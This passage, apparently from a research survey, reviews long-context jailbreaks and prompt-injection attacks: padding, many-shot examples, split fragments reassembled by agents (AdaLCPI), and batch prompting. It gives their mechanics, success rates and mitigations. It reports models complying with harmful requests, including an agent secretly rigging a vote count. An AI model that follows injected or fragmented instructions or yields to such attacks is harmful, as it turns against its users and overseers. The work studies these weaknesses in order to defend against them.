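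On 80 harmful requests, Ninja raised the attack success rate from 23.7% to 58.8% against Llama-3.1-8B, and from 23.7% to 42.5% against Qwen2.5-7B. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rate rose only from 23% to 29%. Mistral-7B refused less often as the filler grew, but the success rate against it fell from 58% to 54.5% because the model got worse at producing what the attacker wanted. The AgentHarm study showed the same tradeoff between obedience and ability.

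Shah and colleagues also asked how an attacker should use a fixed token budget. If each attempt consists of a request of about 100 tokens and L tokens of filler, a budget of B tokens allows N = B / (100 + L) attempts. The best filler length was 1,000 tokens for a budget of 10,000 and 10,000 tokens for a budget of 50,000. With the larger budget, about five long attempts did better than 500 short ones, going by the average success rate per request.

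Two other results weaken the claim that a long context is enough by itself to make the attack work. Irrelevant filler (random web-page code) had much less effect than passages on the topic of the request. With 20,000 tokens of context, the attack worked best when the request came at the start and was much less effective when it came at the end.

This position effect is the reverse of the one in LongPIBench, where late injections worked better. Both effects may have the same cause. Text near the point where the model starts writing probably has more influence on what it writes. An openly harmful request placed there triggers a refusal, because safety training mostly shows models such requests with a refusal straight after them. An injection asking for something ordinary, like approving a code change, doesn't trigger that refusal. Ninja also has the advantage that its request comes from the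 user, so the model doesn't have to decide whether the source has the authority to make it.

In August 2026 Kim and colleagues published a retest as part of a comparison of jailbreaks. They used 100 harmful questions and the 5,000-word version of Ninja.

| Model | No attack | Ninja |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 40% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 2% | 30% |
| Phi-4-14B | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | 0% | 0% |
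| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 8% |

The average was 13.2%, and 9.1% on a second set of 313 questions. The original finding held on Llama-3.1-8B, where the gain of 38 percentage points was close to the 35 that Shah and colleagues measured. It mostly didn't carry over to newer commercial models. Differences in training probably explain this. Size doesn't, because Phi-4-14B is a fairly small open model and resisted almost completely.

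The retest used only one length, and the filler wasn't adapted to the newer models, so a longer or better-tuned Ninja might do better. In the same comparison, CodeChameleon, an older jailbreak that disguises the request as code, still succeeded against GPT-5.3-Chat 22% of the time and against Claude Sonnet 4.6 12% of the time. But 5,000 words of relevant, harmless text did not jailbreak either model, which would be surprising if length reliably weakened a model's safety training.

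Shah and colleagues also tested an agent, OpenAI's o3. It refused when a user asked it to count the votes in a student council election and secretly ensure that one candidate won. When the user added the secret task after a few turns of work, o3 carried it out. Shah and colleagues present this as a sign that long histories make models less safe, but the two requests differed in timing and in the work that preceded them, as well as in context length. Isolating the effect of length would require a version with the same number of turns and much shorter tool results.

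### Is length alone enough?

A longer context probably does not make a model with little resistance more likely to obey an injected instruction, at least up to the length of an academic paper. *MINE* found average changes of between −3 and +5 percentage points across three models, and the increase in LongPIBench was six or eight points. A model that already obeys most injections in an abstract has little resistance for a longer document to reduce.

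The effect of length is harder to judge for models that do resist injections, which are the ones people would want to use. The collapse of the warning in *MINE* suggests that resistance can depend on length even when obedience doesn't. The controlled test in LongPIBench gives a stronger reason for concern, because a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to ignore injections obeyed none of them in abstracts but most of them in full papers. However, agents built on newer models showed no increase in obedience with Guo and colleagues' coding files or the complete instructions in *Divide and Inject*. Those tests cover only a few models and modest lengths, so they can't rule out that trained resistance weakens at 50,000 or 100,000 tokens.

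Liu and colleagues conclude that their test establishes that adding harmless text has an effect, but not how it works. That conclusion is fair for the defended models but too strong for the undefended one. Running the same test on GPT-5.6 would help. It followed 61% of the fake notices in long documents, but they report no figure for it on abstracts. If that figure were close to 61%, the wording of the notice would be enough to explain the result. If it were close to the 8% that GPT-5.6 scored without any attack, length would be the most likely explanation.

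## Attacks that need a long context: many examples and scattered fragments

Adding harmless filler around a complete injection changes little, but a long context also gives attackers room to add more text. They can include hundreds of examples of bad behaviour for the model to copy, or split an instruction into pieces and scatter them through a document. The first method worked on all five models in the original 2024 tests but now fails against most models. The second works on many current agents, though it needs only a few pages of text rather than a very long context.

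### Many-shot jailbreaking

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. A model given a list of English words with their French translations will translate the next word on the list. Researchers call this in-context learning, and users rely on it to show a model what they want.

During 2023 the largest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million, leaving room for hundreds of examples. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used this room for examples of an assistant complying with requests it should refuse. They had a model without safety training write the examples as question-and-answer pairs. They then shuffled the pairs, formatted them as a conversation ending with the question they wanted answered, and sent it all to the target model as one prompt. The attack needs API access because ordinary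 chat apps don't let users insert invented turns.

The attack never worked on Claude 2.0 with five examples but worked consistently with 256, and the share of harmful answers was still rising in prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens. In a test of malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B adopt the harmful behaviour. The examples didn't have to match the final question as long as they were varied. Examples about discrimination alone didn't produce harmful answers to questions about deception, but a mixture of every topic except deception worked as well as examples about deception.

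The effect of adding examples followed a power law:

−E[log P(harmful response)] = C·n^(−α) + K,

where n is the number of examples. The left side is the average negative log-probability of a harmful response, so a lower value means that the response is more likely. C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly the model learns from further examples, and K is a floor that the curve approaches. If K is zero, the curve becomes a straight line on logarithmic axes, with log C as its intercept and −α as its slope.

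With K at zero, an attacker who wants to bring the left side down to some level L needs

n = (C / L)^(1/α)

examples. Suppose α is 0.5. A defence that doubles C then forces the attacker to use four times as many examples, which is a nuisance in a small context window and no great obstacle in a large one. A defence that brings α close to zero would stop the attack at any length.

Anil and colleagues found similar power laws when models learned harmless tasks from examples, which suggests that the attack uses the same ability. They also found that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had higher values of α, meaning they learned better from examples and needed fewer bad ones.

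### What fine-tuning did to the curve

Ordinary safety training made harmful answers less likely when the prompt had no examples, but each added example helped the attacker as much as before. Anil and colleagues then trained models on the attack itself, pairing prompts of up to ten harmful examples with harmless replies. They tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, and tested it on attacks of up to 30 examples. They also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good answers. With both methods, each added example still helped the attacker about as much as before.

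Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) later had more success in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 prompts that mixed normal conversations with attacks containing 8 to 65 examples. The slope flattened on all four of their question sets, often to about zero. The longest attacks, which mostly had 48 examples, easily succeeded against the original model, but fine-tuning nearly eliminated those failures.

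The most likely reason the results differ is the length of the attacks used in training. Anil and colleagues tested their supervised models on attacks up to three times as long as those in training, while Ackerman and Panickssery stayed within the lengths they had trained on. On one question set the slope did not disappear, and they projected that the fine-tuned model would fail at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. Training can therefore flatten the curve over the lengths it covers, but neither experiment shows that it protects against much longer attacks.

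Anil and colleagues cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% by placing warnings both before and after a prompt with 205 examples. The warning after the prompt may account for most of the drop, since a warning placed only before a long passage lost much of its effect in *MINE*.

### The retest

Kim and colleagues included a 128-example version of the attack in their August 2026 comparison of jailbreaks. Across 100 harmful questions, it never succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4-14B, GPT-5.3-Chat or Gemini 3 Flash. Its success rate was 4% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 8% against Qwen-3-8B. The average across the six models was 2.0% on these questions and 0.7% on the second set.

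This is probably due in large part to developers having had two years to train against a well-known attack. But the retest used only one length, which can mislead. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) found that success against Llama and Qwen models rose and fell unevenly as the number of examples grew. In one set of tests, the rate for Llama-3.2-3B swung between 0% and 100%.

The zero for Llama-3.1-8B is also hard to reconcile with Ackerman and Panickssery, who easily jailbroke the same model with fewer examples. The format may matter. Their basic attack used the genuine tags that mark user and assistant turns. When they assumed that the system strips those tags and the attacker has to invent substitutes, jailbreaks disappeared on three of the four question sets, even without fine-tuning. An attacker who controls only a web page would face the same restriction wherever developers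 filter tags out of tool results.

Invented tags may not always weaken the attack much. In the 2024 experiments, changing the tags seemed to make it slightly stronger. Anil and colleagues found that, over many examples, a model's internal representations of unfamiliar tags came to resemble those of the real ones. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models infer who is speaking partly from style. A long fake conversation in a document might therefore confuse an agent about who said what, but the many-shot experiments studied jailbreaks and didn't test this.

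### Harmful requests in pieces

An attacker can also use the space to hide a request. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, took 100 harmful requests from an existing benchmark and put each into a context in four ways:

- **Stated outright.** The whole request appears in one place.
- **Two pieces.** One piece might give an action and the other its target, and the model has only to put them together.
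- **Three pieces in a chain.** Each piece depends on the one before.
- **Four pieces with a missing link, or "multi-hop".** The first two pieces imply an idea that neither states, and the model must work it out before it can use the other two.

A harmless recipe illustrates the multi-hop form. One passage lists egg whites and sugar, a second says that the mixture must stand in stiff peaks, and two more give the oven temperature and the baking time. The reader has to infer the whisking from the first two passages, then connect it to the others to arrive at the instruction "make a meringue", which no passage states.

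Every prompt ended with the same neutral request to describe the complete procedure. The shortest version contained only the pieces and that request. In the longer ones, the researchers scattered the pieces at random through 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of text from old books. They ran the 1,200 prompts on 15 models. A judge model scored each response from 1 to 5, and every response below 5 counted as safe, so "safe" includes partial and muddled answers as well as refusals.

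| Form of the request | Safe with no filler | Safe at 16,000 tokens | Safe at 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Two pieces | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Three pieces in a chain | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| Four pieces, multi-hop | 52% | 40% | 40% |

Context length alone had little effect when requests were stated outright. More than half of the five-point drop came from one model, Gemini 3 Flash, which fell from 100% to 55%.

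Splitting a request reduced safety far more, and most of the drop occurred without any filler. Averaged over the three split forms, models were 44.4 percentage points less safe than with stated requests when there was no filler. The gap grew to 52.6 points at 16,000 tokens and was the same at 64,000. The eight-point increase is probably a real effect of length, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two gaps don't overlap.

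Individual models varied much more than the average. On the multi-hop form, GPT-oss-120b fell from 93% safe with no filler to 37% at 64,000 tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 84% to 42%. Two models became safer, with Qwen3-next-80b-thinking rising from 29% to 64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 9% to 36%. GPT-4o-mini scored 32% at both lengths. The other twelve all became less safe, though some already scored low with no filler. GPT-4.1, for example, went from 17% to 13%.

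A model that can't combine the pieces of a harmful goal will look safe, just as an agent that can't finish its tasks looks resistant to injection. To check for this, Fu and colleagues replaced the harmful goals with harmless ones and split those in the same ways. GPT-oss-20b reconstructed the harmless multi-hop goals every time at 64,000 tokens, yet only 40% of its responses to the harmful ones were safe. GPT-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash reconstructed between 95% and 100% of the harmless split goals at every length. These models could combine the pieces but often didn't refuse the harmful goals. The check didn't cover the two models that became safer as the context grew, so they may have lost track of the pieces.

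In an independent model's check of all 300 split requests, no single piece gave away the full request, but 54% of the requests had at least one piece with some sign of harmful intent. Models often answered despite these signs.

All these cases are jailbreaks, since the user supplies both the document and the question. An agent that finds pieces of an instruction in someone else's email has another reason to ignore them, because its user never asked for the result.

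### Splitting an injection

*Divide and Inject*, published in September 2026, applies the idea to agents. Its attack, AdaLCPI (adaptive long-context prompt injection), consists of two fragments, some filler and a cue. One fragment might specify what to send, and the other who should receive it. The cue comes at the end and doesn't mention the goal. It only instructs the agent to find the fragments, combine them and carry out the result. All of this is in material the agent will fetch with its tools.

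The first wording rarely works, so the attacker improves it by trial and error. GPT-4o scores how close the target agent's actions came to the attacker's goal and suggests a change, and GPT-4.1 rewrites the fragments and the cue. The filler and the positions of the fragments stay fixed. A search starts with nine candidates and adds up to six in each of 20 rounds, so the target agent runs at most 129 times. The search ends as soon as one candidate succeeds, or after eight rounds without a better score.

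*Divide and Inject* tests this on seven models in simulated email, GitHub and Slack environments. Each environment has three ordinary user tasks and nine attacker goals, which cover stealing data, damaging someone's reputation and deleting things. That makes 27 task-goal pairs per environment and 81 per model.

With 8,000 tokens of filler, the attack achieved 61.4% of the goals. The same search achieved 32.8% with a complete instruction and no filler, and fixed fragments with no search achieved 5.1%. The searching attack's success rate is the share of goals for which the attacker found something that worked within the allowed number of tries, so it is a poor guide to the chance that one planted document hijacks an agent. Part of the increase from 5.1% to 61.4% must come from having more tries. The comparison with complete instructions is fairer because both searches had the same budget.

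How much splitting the instruction helped the attack depended heavily on the model. Splitting raised the success rate from 9.9% to 71.6% against Qwen-3.6-27B, but only from 56.8% to 58.0% against GPT-4.1. Against Ministral-3-14B, an older search method that uses complete instructions succeeded 84.0% of the time, compared with 61.7% for the fragments. GPT-5.6-Luna was the most resistant of the seven models. The complete instruction worked on it 1.2% of the time and the fragments 8.6%, and the fragments succeeded only in the email environment. With 16,000 tokens of filler, the fragments' success rate rose to 14.8%, which is still low but about twelve times what developers would expect from testing only the complete instruction.

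### What the filler does

To separate the effects of splitting and filler, *Divide and Inject* tests four of the models with each alone, both together, and neither. It runs a separate search for each combination, with the same budget.

| Model | Complete, no filler | Complete, 8,000 tokens | Fragments, no filler | Fragments, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 9.9% | 18.5% | 0% | 71.6% |
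| GPT-5.1 | 46.9% | 29.6% | 0% | 65.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 23.5% | 17.3% | 0% | 72.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 37.0% | 35.8% | 0% | 91.4% |
| Average | 29.3% | 25.3% | 0% | 75.3% |

Adding filler raised the success rate of fragmented instructions by 75 points but did nothing for complete ones. Splitting the instruction without adding filler made the attack useless, so an experiment that varied only the filler or only the splitting would have missed the effect.

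The attack had shown its largest gains on these four models, so 75.3% overstates its general effectiveness. On the other three, fragments with 8,000 tokens averaged 42.8% in the paper's main results, and complete instructions without filler averaged 37.4%. That five-point advantage could easily disappear with a different set of tasks. But repeated searches on the four selected models gave similar results each time, so their gains weren't due to luck.

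The amount of filler mattered much less than its presence. For the same four models as in the main results, fragments succeeded about 70% of the time with 2,000 tokens of filler, 73% with 4,000, 75% with 8,000 and 70% with 16,000. Nearly all of the increase over zero filler came within the first 2,000 tokens, or roughly three pages. The pattern across all seven models was almost as flat, except in Slack, where average success rose steadily from 40% with 2,000 tokens to 60% with 16,000.

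This seems at odds with the results of Fu and colleagues, whose split requests did most of their damage with no filler. The difference may be who gives the final instruction. In their tests the user asks for the procedure, which gives the model a legitimate reason to combine the pieces, whereas in AdaLCPI the cue comes from the attacker. Without filler, the planted text is just two labelled fragments and an order to act on them, which must look very suspicious. A few pages of ordinary prose could make it look like a document that happens to include some instructions. This explanation is a guess, though, and a zero on all four models is striking enough that it may reflect a quirk of the set-up. Runs with 100, 500 and 1,000 tokens of filler would show where the attack starts to work, and replacing the prose with random characters would show whether the filler has to be readable.

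Another test removed fragments from attacks that had already succeeded. The cue alone never worked. The cue with one fragment worked between 0% and 29% of the time, depending on the model and environment, and the second fragment was usually more useful than the first. So most of the attacks needed both fragments, but in some, the search had put nearly the whole instruction into one.

The attack also worked when the fragments arrived in separate tool results instead of one document, with the filler divided between them. With 16,000 tokens in total, its success rate averaged 47.6%, and it succeeded at least once on six of the seven models.

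| Model | Fragments in one tool result | Fragments in separate tool results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 66.7% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 14.8% | 0% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 72.8% | 3.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 63.0% | 96.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.7% | 44.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 71.6% | 51.9% |

The columns don't isolate the effect of separating the fragments. The version with separate results also repeated each fragment three times and opened with a short passage encouraging the agent to remember related information. Those additions may be why GPT-5.1 and Ministral-3-14B did worse when the fragments were further apart. Even with them, the attack almost stopped working on Qwen-3.6-27B.

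An attacker targeting the Lisbon assistant could put half of an instruction in an email and the other half on a travel page. A filter that checks each tool result separately would never process the complete instruction. But the attacker would need to control both places and be fairly sure that the assistant would read them in the same run. As with other adaptive attacks, the attacker must also be able to test wordings on the target agent, which is much easier with a product that anyone can buy than with a company's private system.

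### How a useful skill becomes a weakness

AdaLCPI depends on an agent's ability to connect scattered pieces of information. Users want the same ability when they need an agent to combine a date in one email with a fare on a website and a preference mentioned last week. An agent that forgot the first fragment before it reached the second would be immune to the attack, but it would also be of little use for tasks like planning a trip.

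For a split request or instruction, success requires two things:

P(success) = P(combines the pieces) × P(goes along with the result, given that it combined them).

The first factor rises as models get better at reading long contexts, so the attack becomes more likely to work unless the second factor falls. Developers mostly train and test refusals on openly stated harmful requests, which does little to lower the second factor when the request appears only in the model's own reasoning.

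Under this formula, greater capability makes models easier to attack only up to a point. In the three models that Fu and colleagues checked with harmless goals, the first factor was already close to 1, so better reading can't raise their risk much further. Any further change has to come through the second factor, on which some developers have evidently done better than others. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro have fairly similar scores for long queries on LMArena, a public ranking of chatbots, yet at 64,000 tokens GPT-5.2 gave safe responses to 78% of the multi-hop requests and Gemini 3 Pro to 11%.

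Many-shot jailbreaking had the same cause, since larger models learned faster from bad examples as well as good ones. The attack has nearly disappeared on recent models, even though they still learn from examples, which suggests that developers can keep a skill while blocking at least one way of abusing it. Scattered fragments may be harder to block, because two notes about a report and its recipient look like ordinary office correspondence, while hundreds of harmful answers in a row form an obvious pattern to train against.

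### What more reasoning changes

Many models reason in writing before they answer, and users or developers can often set how much. Fu and colleagues varied this setting on GPT-oss-120b. With no filler, the share of safe responses to split requests was 72% at low effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. At 64,000 tokens, it was 12%, 40% and 63%. The longer context lowered the safe share by 60 percentage points at low effort and 29 at high effort, so extra reasoning roughly halved the drop but still left more than a third of the long-context responses unsafe.

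The model's reasoning gives some idea of why. With contexts of 16,000 tokens, GPT-oss-20b at low effort usually put the pieces together and answered immediately. It failed to recognise that the result was harmful in 73% of cases, compared with 13% at high effort. The share of cases in which it recognised a problem but complied anyway with a warning fell only from 20% to 10%. Fu and colleagues suggest that combining the pieces and judging the result compete for a limited amount of reasoning, so a model that reasons little uses most of that reasoning to combine the pieces. The average chain of reasoning grew from about 300 characters at low effort to nearly 3,900 at high effort.

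One safety training method designed for reasoning models raised the average share of safe responses to split requests from 34% to 82% on a small model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. But the trained model also refused 41% of the harmless requests in a separate test, up from 1.6% before training.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI had already found that reasoning helps against many-shot attacks. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), they gave o1-preview and o1-mini arithmetic problems along with a block of text the models were told to ignore. The attacker filled that block with examples meant to make the model give a wrong answer, such as 42 for every problem. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but the success rate mostly fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. In some cases it rose at first, because the model also needs reasoning to work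 out what the attacker wants. More reasoning also protected a model that browsed a web page full of injected instructions.

Those tasks had clear rules. For harmful requests where the rules are open to interpretation, Zaremba and colleagues found that attackers could often find a wording that didn't clearly break any policy, and longer reasoning didn't reduce their success. Some of AdaLCPI's goals may be similarly ambiguous. Sending a report to someone outside the company is sometimes a leak and sometimes the agent's job, and longer reasoning won't help the agent tell which unless it also considers where the instruction came from. *Divide and Inject* does not vary reasoning effort, so we don't know how much longer reasoning would help against fragments in an agent's tool results.

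Reasoning can also help attackers if they can see it. According to *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), longer reasoning made smaller open models more resistant to prompt injection when it stayed hidden, but less robust when attackers could see the intermediate steps. AdaLCPI's search already improves its fragments using only the agent's tool calls and replies. If it could also see in the agent's reasoning why the agent hesitated, it would probably need fewer tries.

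## Do several tasks at once weaken a model more than length alone?

Giving a model several tasks at once makes it easier to jailbreak than length alone does. A list of a dozen short questions can get past refusals that thousands of words of padding do not. It is much less certain that this holds for hijacking, because nearly all the tests use a single prompt, usually with the user as the attacker, and injections worked less often on Guo and colleagues' coding agents when the agents had several tasks.

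### One harmful question among harmless ones

With batch prompting, a company that has fifty questions about a long document can send the document once, followed by all the questions, instead of paying a model to process it fifty times. Kim and colleagues tested whether models still refuse a harmful question in such a list.

Their attack is a single prompt containing one harmful question, placed first or second, and eleven school mathematics problems. The harmful questions come from JailbreakBench, a public set of 100. An attack succeeds if at least two of three safety classifiers label the answer harmful.

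| Model | Harmful question alone | Alone, with the batch template | In a batch of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 3% | 55% |
| Phi-4-14B | 0% | 1% | 65% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 2% | not reported | 82% |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | 0% | 1% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | not reported | 53% |

The batch attack averaged 62.2% on these questions and 66.6% on the second set of 313. The best of the seven older jailbreaks in the comparison, CodeChameleon, averaged 51.3% and 53.5%.

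The middle column is a control for the attack's wording. The batch template asks for step-by-step answers and forbids apologies and warnings, which is itself a jailbreak attempt. It almost never worked with a single question, so the template alone isn't enough. But the comparison has no batch without the template, so it doesn't show whether the extra questions alone would be enough. A company that batches its questions to save money has no reason to forbid refusals, so the 62.2% probably overstates how often an ordinary batch would get a harmful question answered.

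The team ran the commercial models in April 2026 and reported the weakness to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so newer models may do better.

### Questions against padding

On Llama-3.1-8B, a batch averaging 906 tokens succeeded 55% of the time, while the Ninja attack, at 6,654 tokens, succeeded 40% of the time. With 100 questions, that 15-point gap is only just larger than chance would explain, and the template also helped the batch. The evidence is stronger on Phi-4-14B, GPT-5.3-Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the batch succeeded more than half the time and Ninja had almost no effect.

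Kim and colleagues also lengthened the batch in two ways. When they kept 12 questions but added irrelevant text, taking the prompt from 936 to 4,000 tokens, the attack success rate on Qwen-3-8B fell from 82% to 79%. When they raised the number of questions from 12 to 90, the rate didn't increase on Qwen-3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B. The effect comes mostly from the first few questions and then levels off.

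Neither test replaces the questions with ordinary text, so some of the effect could come from having any unrelated text after the harmful question. The cleanest comparison would keep the template and the harmful question but replace the eleven mathematics problems with 800 tokens of ordinary text.

The position of the harmful question gives some reason to suspect this. The next table shows success rates for batches of seven.

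| Position of the harmful question | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-4-14B | GPT-5.3-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 41% | 37% | 51% |
| 2nd | 48% | 17% | 54% |
| 4th | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| 6th | 19% | 4% | 39% |
| 7th | 5% | 3% | 33% |

Every row has the same number of questions, so the number of tasks can't explain the differences. On the two open models, a harmful question in last place succeeded about as rarely as one sent alone with the template. Their refusals weakened mostly because of the material that followed the question. Ninja also worked best when the request came first. But GPT-5.3-Chat answered a third of the harmful questions even when nothing followed them, so the earlier questions must have had an effect too.

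These figures are also evidence against the explanation that the model copies the compliant pattern of its own previous answers. By the seventh question, it has usually written six helpful answers in a row. Copying should make a seventh more likely, but success was lowest on that question.

Batches, unlike Ninja, worked better when the harmless material was unrelated to the harmful request. With mathematics problems, the attack succeeded 55% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 65% on Phi-4-14B, compared with 31% and 12% with questions on related topics. Related questions may keep the harmful subject prominent until the end of the prompt, where the model starts to write. Adding more harmful questions also lowered the success rate. On GPT-5.3-Chat, it fell from 52% to 9% with two harmful questions in a batch of twelve, and to zero with three.

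### A smaller penalty and a weaker signal

Kim and colleagues tested both of the causes they propose, the shrinking difference in reward and the fading refusal signal.

To measure the difference in reward, they compared three replies to a batch with one harmful question: refusing everything, refusing only the harmful question, and answering everything. They scored these with four public reward models, the kind of model that grades replies during training. As the number of harmless questions grew, the scores of both safe replies fell relative to the score for answering everything, and refusing everything eventually scored worse than answering everything.

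A simple model shows why this might happen. Suppose the score for a reply is the average of its marks over n questions. A helpful answer to a harmless question earns h, an answer to the harmful question costs d, and a refusal scores zero. Then

lead of refusing only the harmful question over answering everything = d / n

lead of refusing everything over answering everything = (d − (n − 1)h) / n.

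If the penalty for a harmful answer is five times the reward for a helpful one, refusing everything becomes worse than answering everything once the batch has more than six questions. The ideal reply always keeps some lead, but that lead halves when the batch grows from one question to two and shrinks by only a twelfth when it grows from eleven to twelve. This pattern matches the early plateau in the attack's success.

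Order clearly matters, however, and an average ignores it. The reward models themselves kept a wider gap when the harmful question came last, so they do something more complicated than averaging. They are also stand-ins for the reward models used to train the six targets, which the companies don't publish.

To find where in the prompt the signal of harm weakens, the team trained two probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probe at the end of the harmful question gave a 91% probability of harm in batches. The probe at the end of the whole prompt gave 85% for batches of two, 42% for six and 17% for ten.

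Part of that fall may be an artefact. The second probe was trained on prompts with one question each, and a batch ends with a mathematics problem, which the probe may correctly classify as harmless. Two other results make a fading signal more plausible. The model paid more attention to the harmful question in successful attacks than in failed ones, so the other questions hadn't simply distracted it. And after the team trained models to refuse only the harmful question in a batch, the weakness nearly disappeared and the internal refusal signal partly recovered.

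Qwen-3-8B's written reasoning also fits this account. With reasoning switched on, the attack's success rate fell from 82% to 65%. In one example of a successful attack, the model identified the question as unsafe in its reasoning and considered refusing, but answered anyway.

### How much one extra task does

Tian and Tandon (2026), in *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks*, build a theory of these attacks on a similar average. They give each task i a probability ε_i that a classifier would judge it harmful, and define the probability for a bundle of k tasks as

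r = (ε_1 + … + ε_k) / k.

A request rated 0.9975 on its own drops to 0.4988 when the attacker adds one harmless task and to 0.2499 with three. The formula is an assumption about how suspicion spreads across bundled tasks, and it too ignores their order.

The experiments, published in October 2026, tested small open models with bundles of up to five harmless tasks. On Qwen3-4B, the attack success rate rose from 3% for direct requests to 86% with one added task and 96% with up to five. On a differently trained version of the same model, the corresponding rates were 0%, 35% and 73%.

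The design doesn't show how much of these jumps came from adding a single task. The attacker had one try with the direct request but twenty at each bundle size, and needed only one of them to work. Another model also rewrote each bundle as a single natural-sounding query, which could soften the harmful part. In one example, a demand for ways around plagiarism software became a researcher's request for help with paraphrasing. Adding more tasks also had a drawback for the attacker, because on several of the models the average reply carried out less of the harmful request.

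### Is the model overloaded?

*Cognitive Overload Attack* (Upadhayay, Behzadan and Karbasi, 2024) describes a jailbreak built on the assumption that too many tasks can overload a model, much as they overload a person's working memory, and make it drop its safety checks. The method comes from psychology experiments in which people do two tasks together and get worse at the second as the first becomes more demanding. The jailbreak prompts made a model do extra tasks, such as writing out long runs of numbers in words or reversing a text, before it answered a question. Answers to harmless questions got worse as the number of extra tasks grew.

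The attack succeeded on 91% of 232 harmful questions against GPT-4 and on all of them against Claude 3 Opus. But the attacker started with the lightest load and moved to a heavier one only after a failure, so the total could only rise as the load increased. Claude 3 Opus had already answered 213 of the 232 at the lightest level. The prompts also disguised every harmful question by wrapping each letter in tags, and disguise alone can defeat safety training. GPT-4's results on JailbreakBench better support the idea that heavier load weakens a model, with no successes at the two lightest levels and 42 at the third. Kim and colleagues tested a 2025 follow-up attack by the same team and found that it succeeded 8% of the time on average and never worked on GPT-5.3-Chat or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

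*Adjacent Words, Divergent Intents* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes JAIL-CON, an attack that comes closer to making a model do two things at once. JAIL-CON alternates the words of a harmful request with those of a harmless one and asks for the two answers in the same alternating form. With up to 100 queries per harmful request, it succeeded 95% of the time on average across six models.

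The results of the attack's two variants fit poorly with the overload theory. The variant in which the model answers both requests succeeded 79% of the time, while the variant in which it ignores the harmless request and writes blanks in place of that answer succeeded 91% of the time. The strange format seems to matter more than the workload, although doing both tasks was hard. GPT-4o's accuracy on mathematics problems was 95% normally, but in the alternating form it was 87% on the first problem and 19% on the second. In the 2026 retest, the success rate of the variant with blanks ranged from 0% on Phi-4-14B and 3% on GPT-5.3-Chat to 88% on Llama-3.1-8B.

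Batch prompting fits the working-memory analogy even less well:

- An overloaded model should get worse at its other work. GPT-5.3-Chat solved 96.6% of the mathematics problems one at a time and 97.2% in batches of twelve, while it answered 52% of the harmful questions. Only Llama-3.1-8B lost noticeable accuracy, about seven percentage points.
- Spare capacity should be lowest at the end of the list, but that is where refusals were most reliable.
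- A limit on capacity should do little until the model reaches it. The batch attack gets most of its effect from the first few questions, and 906 tokens is less than 1% of what Llama-3.1-8B can take in.

A gap in training is a better explanation. These models had been trained to do arithmetic and to refuse requests, but probably not to refuse one item while answering the rest.

### Following many instructions

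Models do run out of capacity when they must obey a long list of rules in one reply. Part of the decline is arithmetic. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o was given one rule at a time. It included required keywords 98% of the time, avoided forbidden ones 95%, wrote the required number of paragraphs 87%, and wrote the required number of sentences 73%. If those chances stayed the same and were independent when the rules were combined, it would satisfy all four only 59% of the time.

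Eliav (2026) tested much longer lists of rules in *Prompt Design at Scale*. Five models wrote short essays with 10 to 160 rules to follow, and a program checked each rule. The table shows how often an essay satisfied all of its rules.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
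| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

The decline is steeper than it would be if each added rule were only one more chance to fail. If Claude Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably as its ten-rule score implies, it would have satisfied all 20 rules 88% of the time and all 40 rules 77% of the time. Extra rules therefore made the others harder to follow. Some of this effect may come from conflicts between rules rather than overload, because most of the added rules required or banned particular words, and the essay's length was fixed.

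An agent's standing instructions can also run to dozens of rules, and one of them may be "don't obey commands found in tool results." A model that breaks at least one rule in almost every reply could break that one. But a planted instruction adds one more thing to follow, and the model could ignore it just as easily. Eliav's rules all came from a legitimate source and had equal standing, so the experiment can't show whether a model would drop the safety rule or the planted instruction first.

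### One planted question that changes the other answers

*Efficient but Vulnerable* (Yue and Yao, 2025) describes the batch experiment closest to hijacking, in which one user attacks the others. A service collects questions from different users and sends them to the model in one prompt. The attacker adds an instruction that applies to every answer in the batch, and the attack succeeds on each question whose answer follows that instruction.

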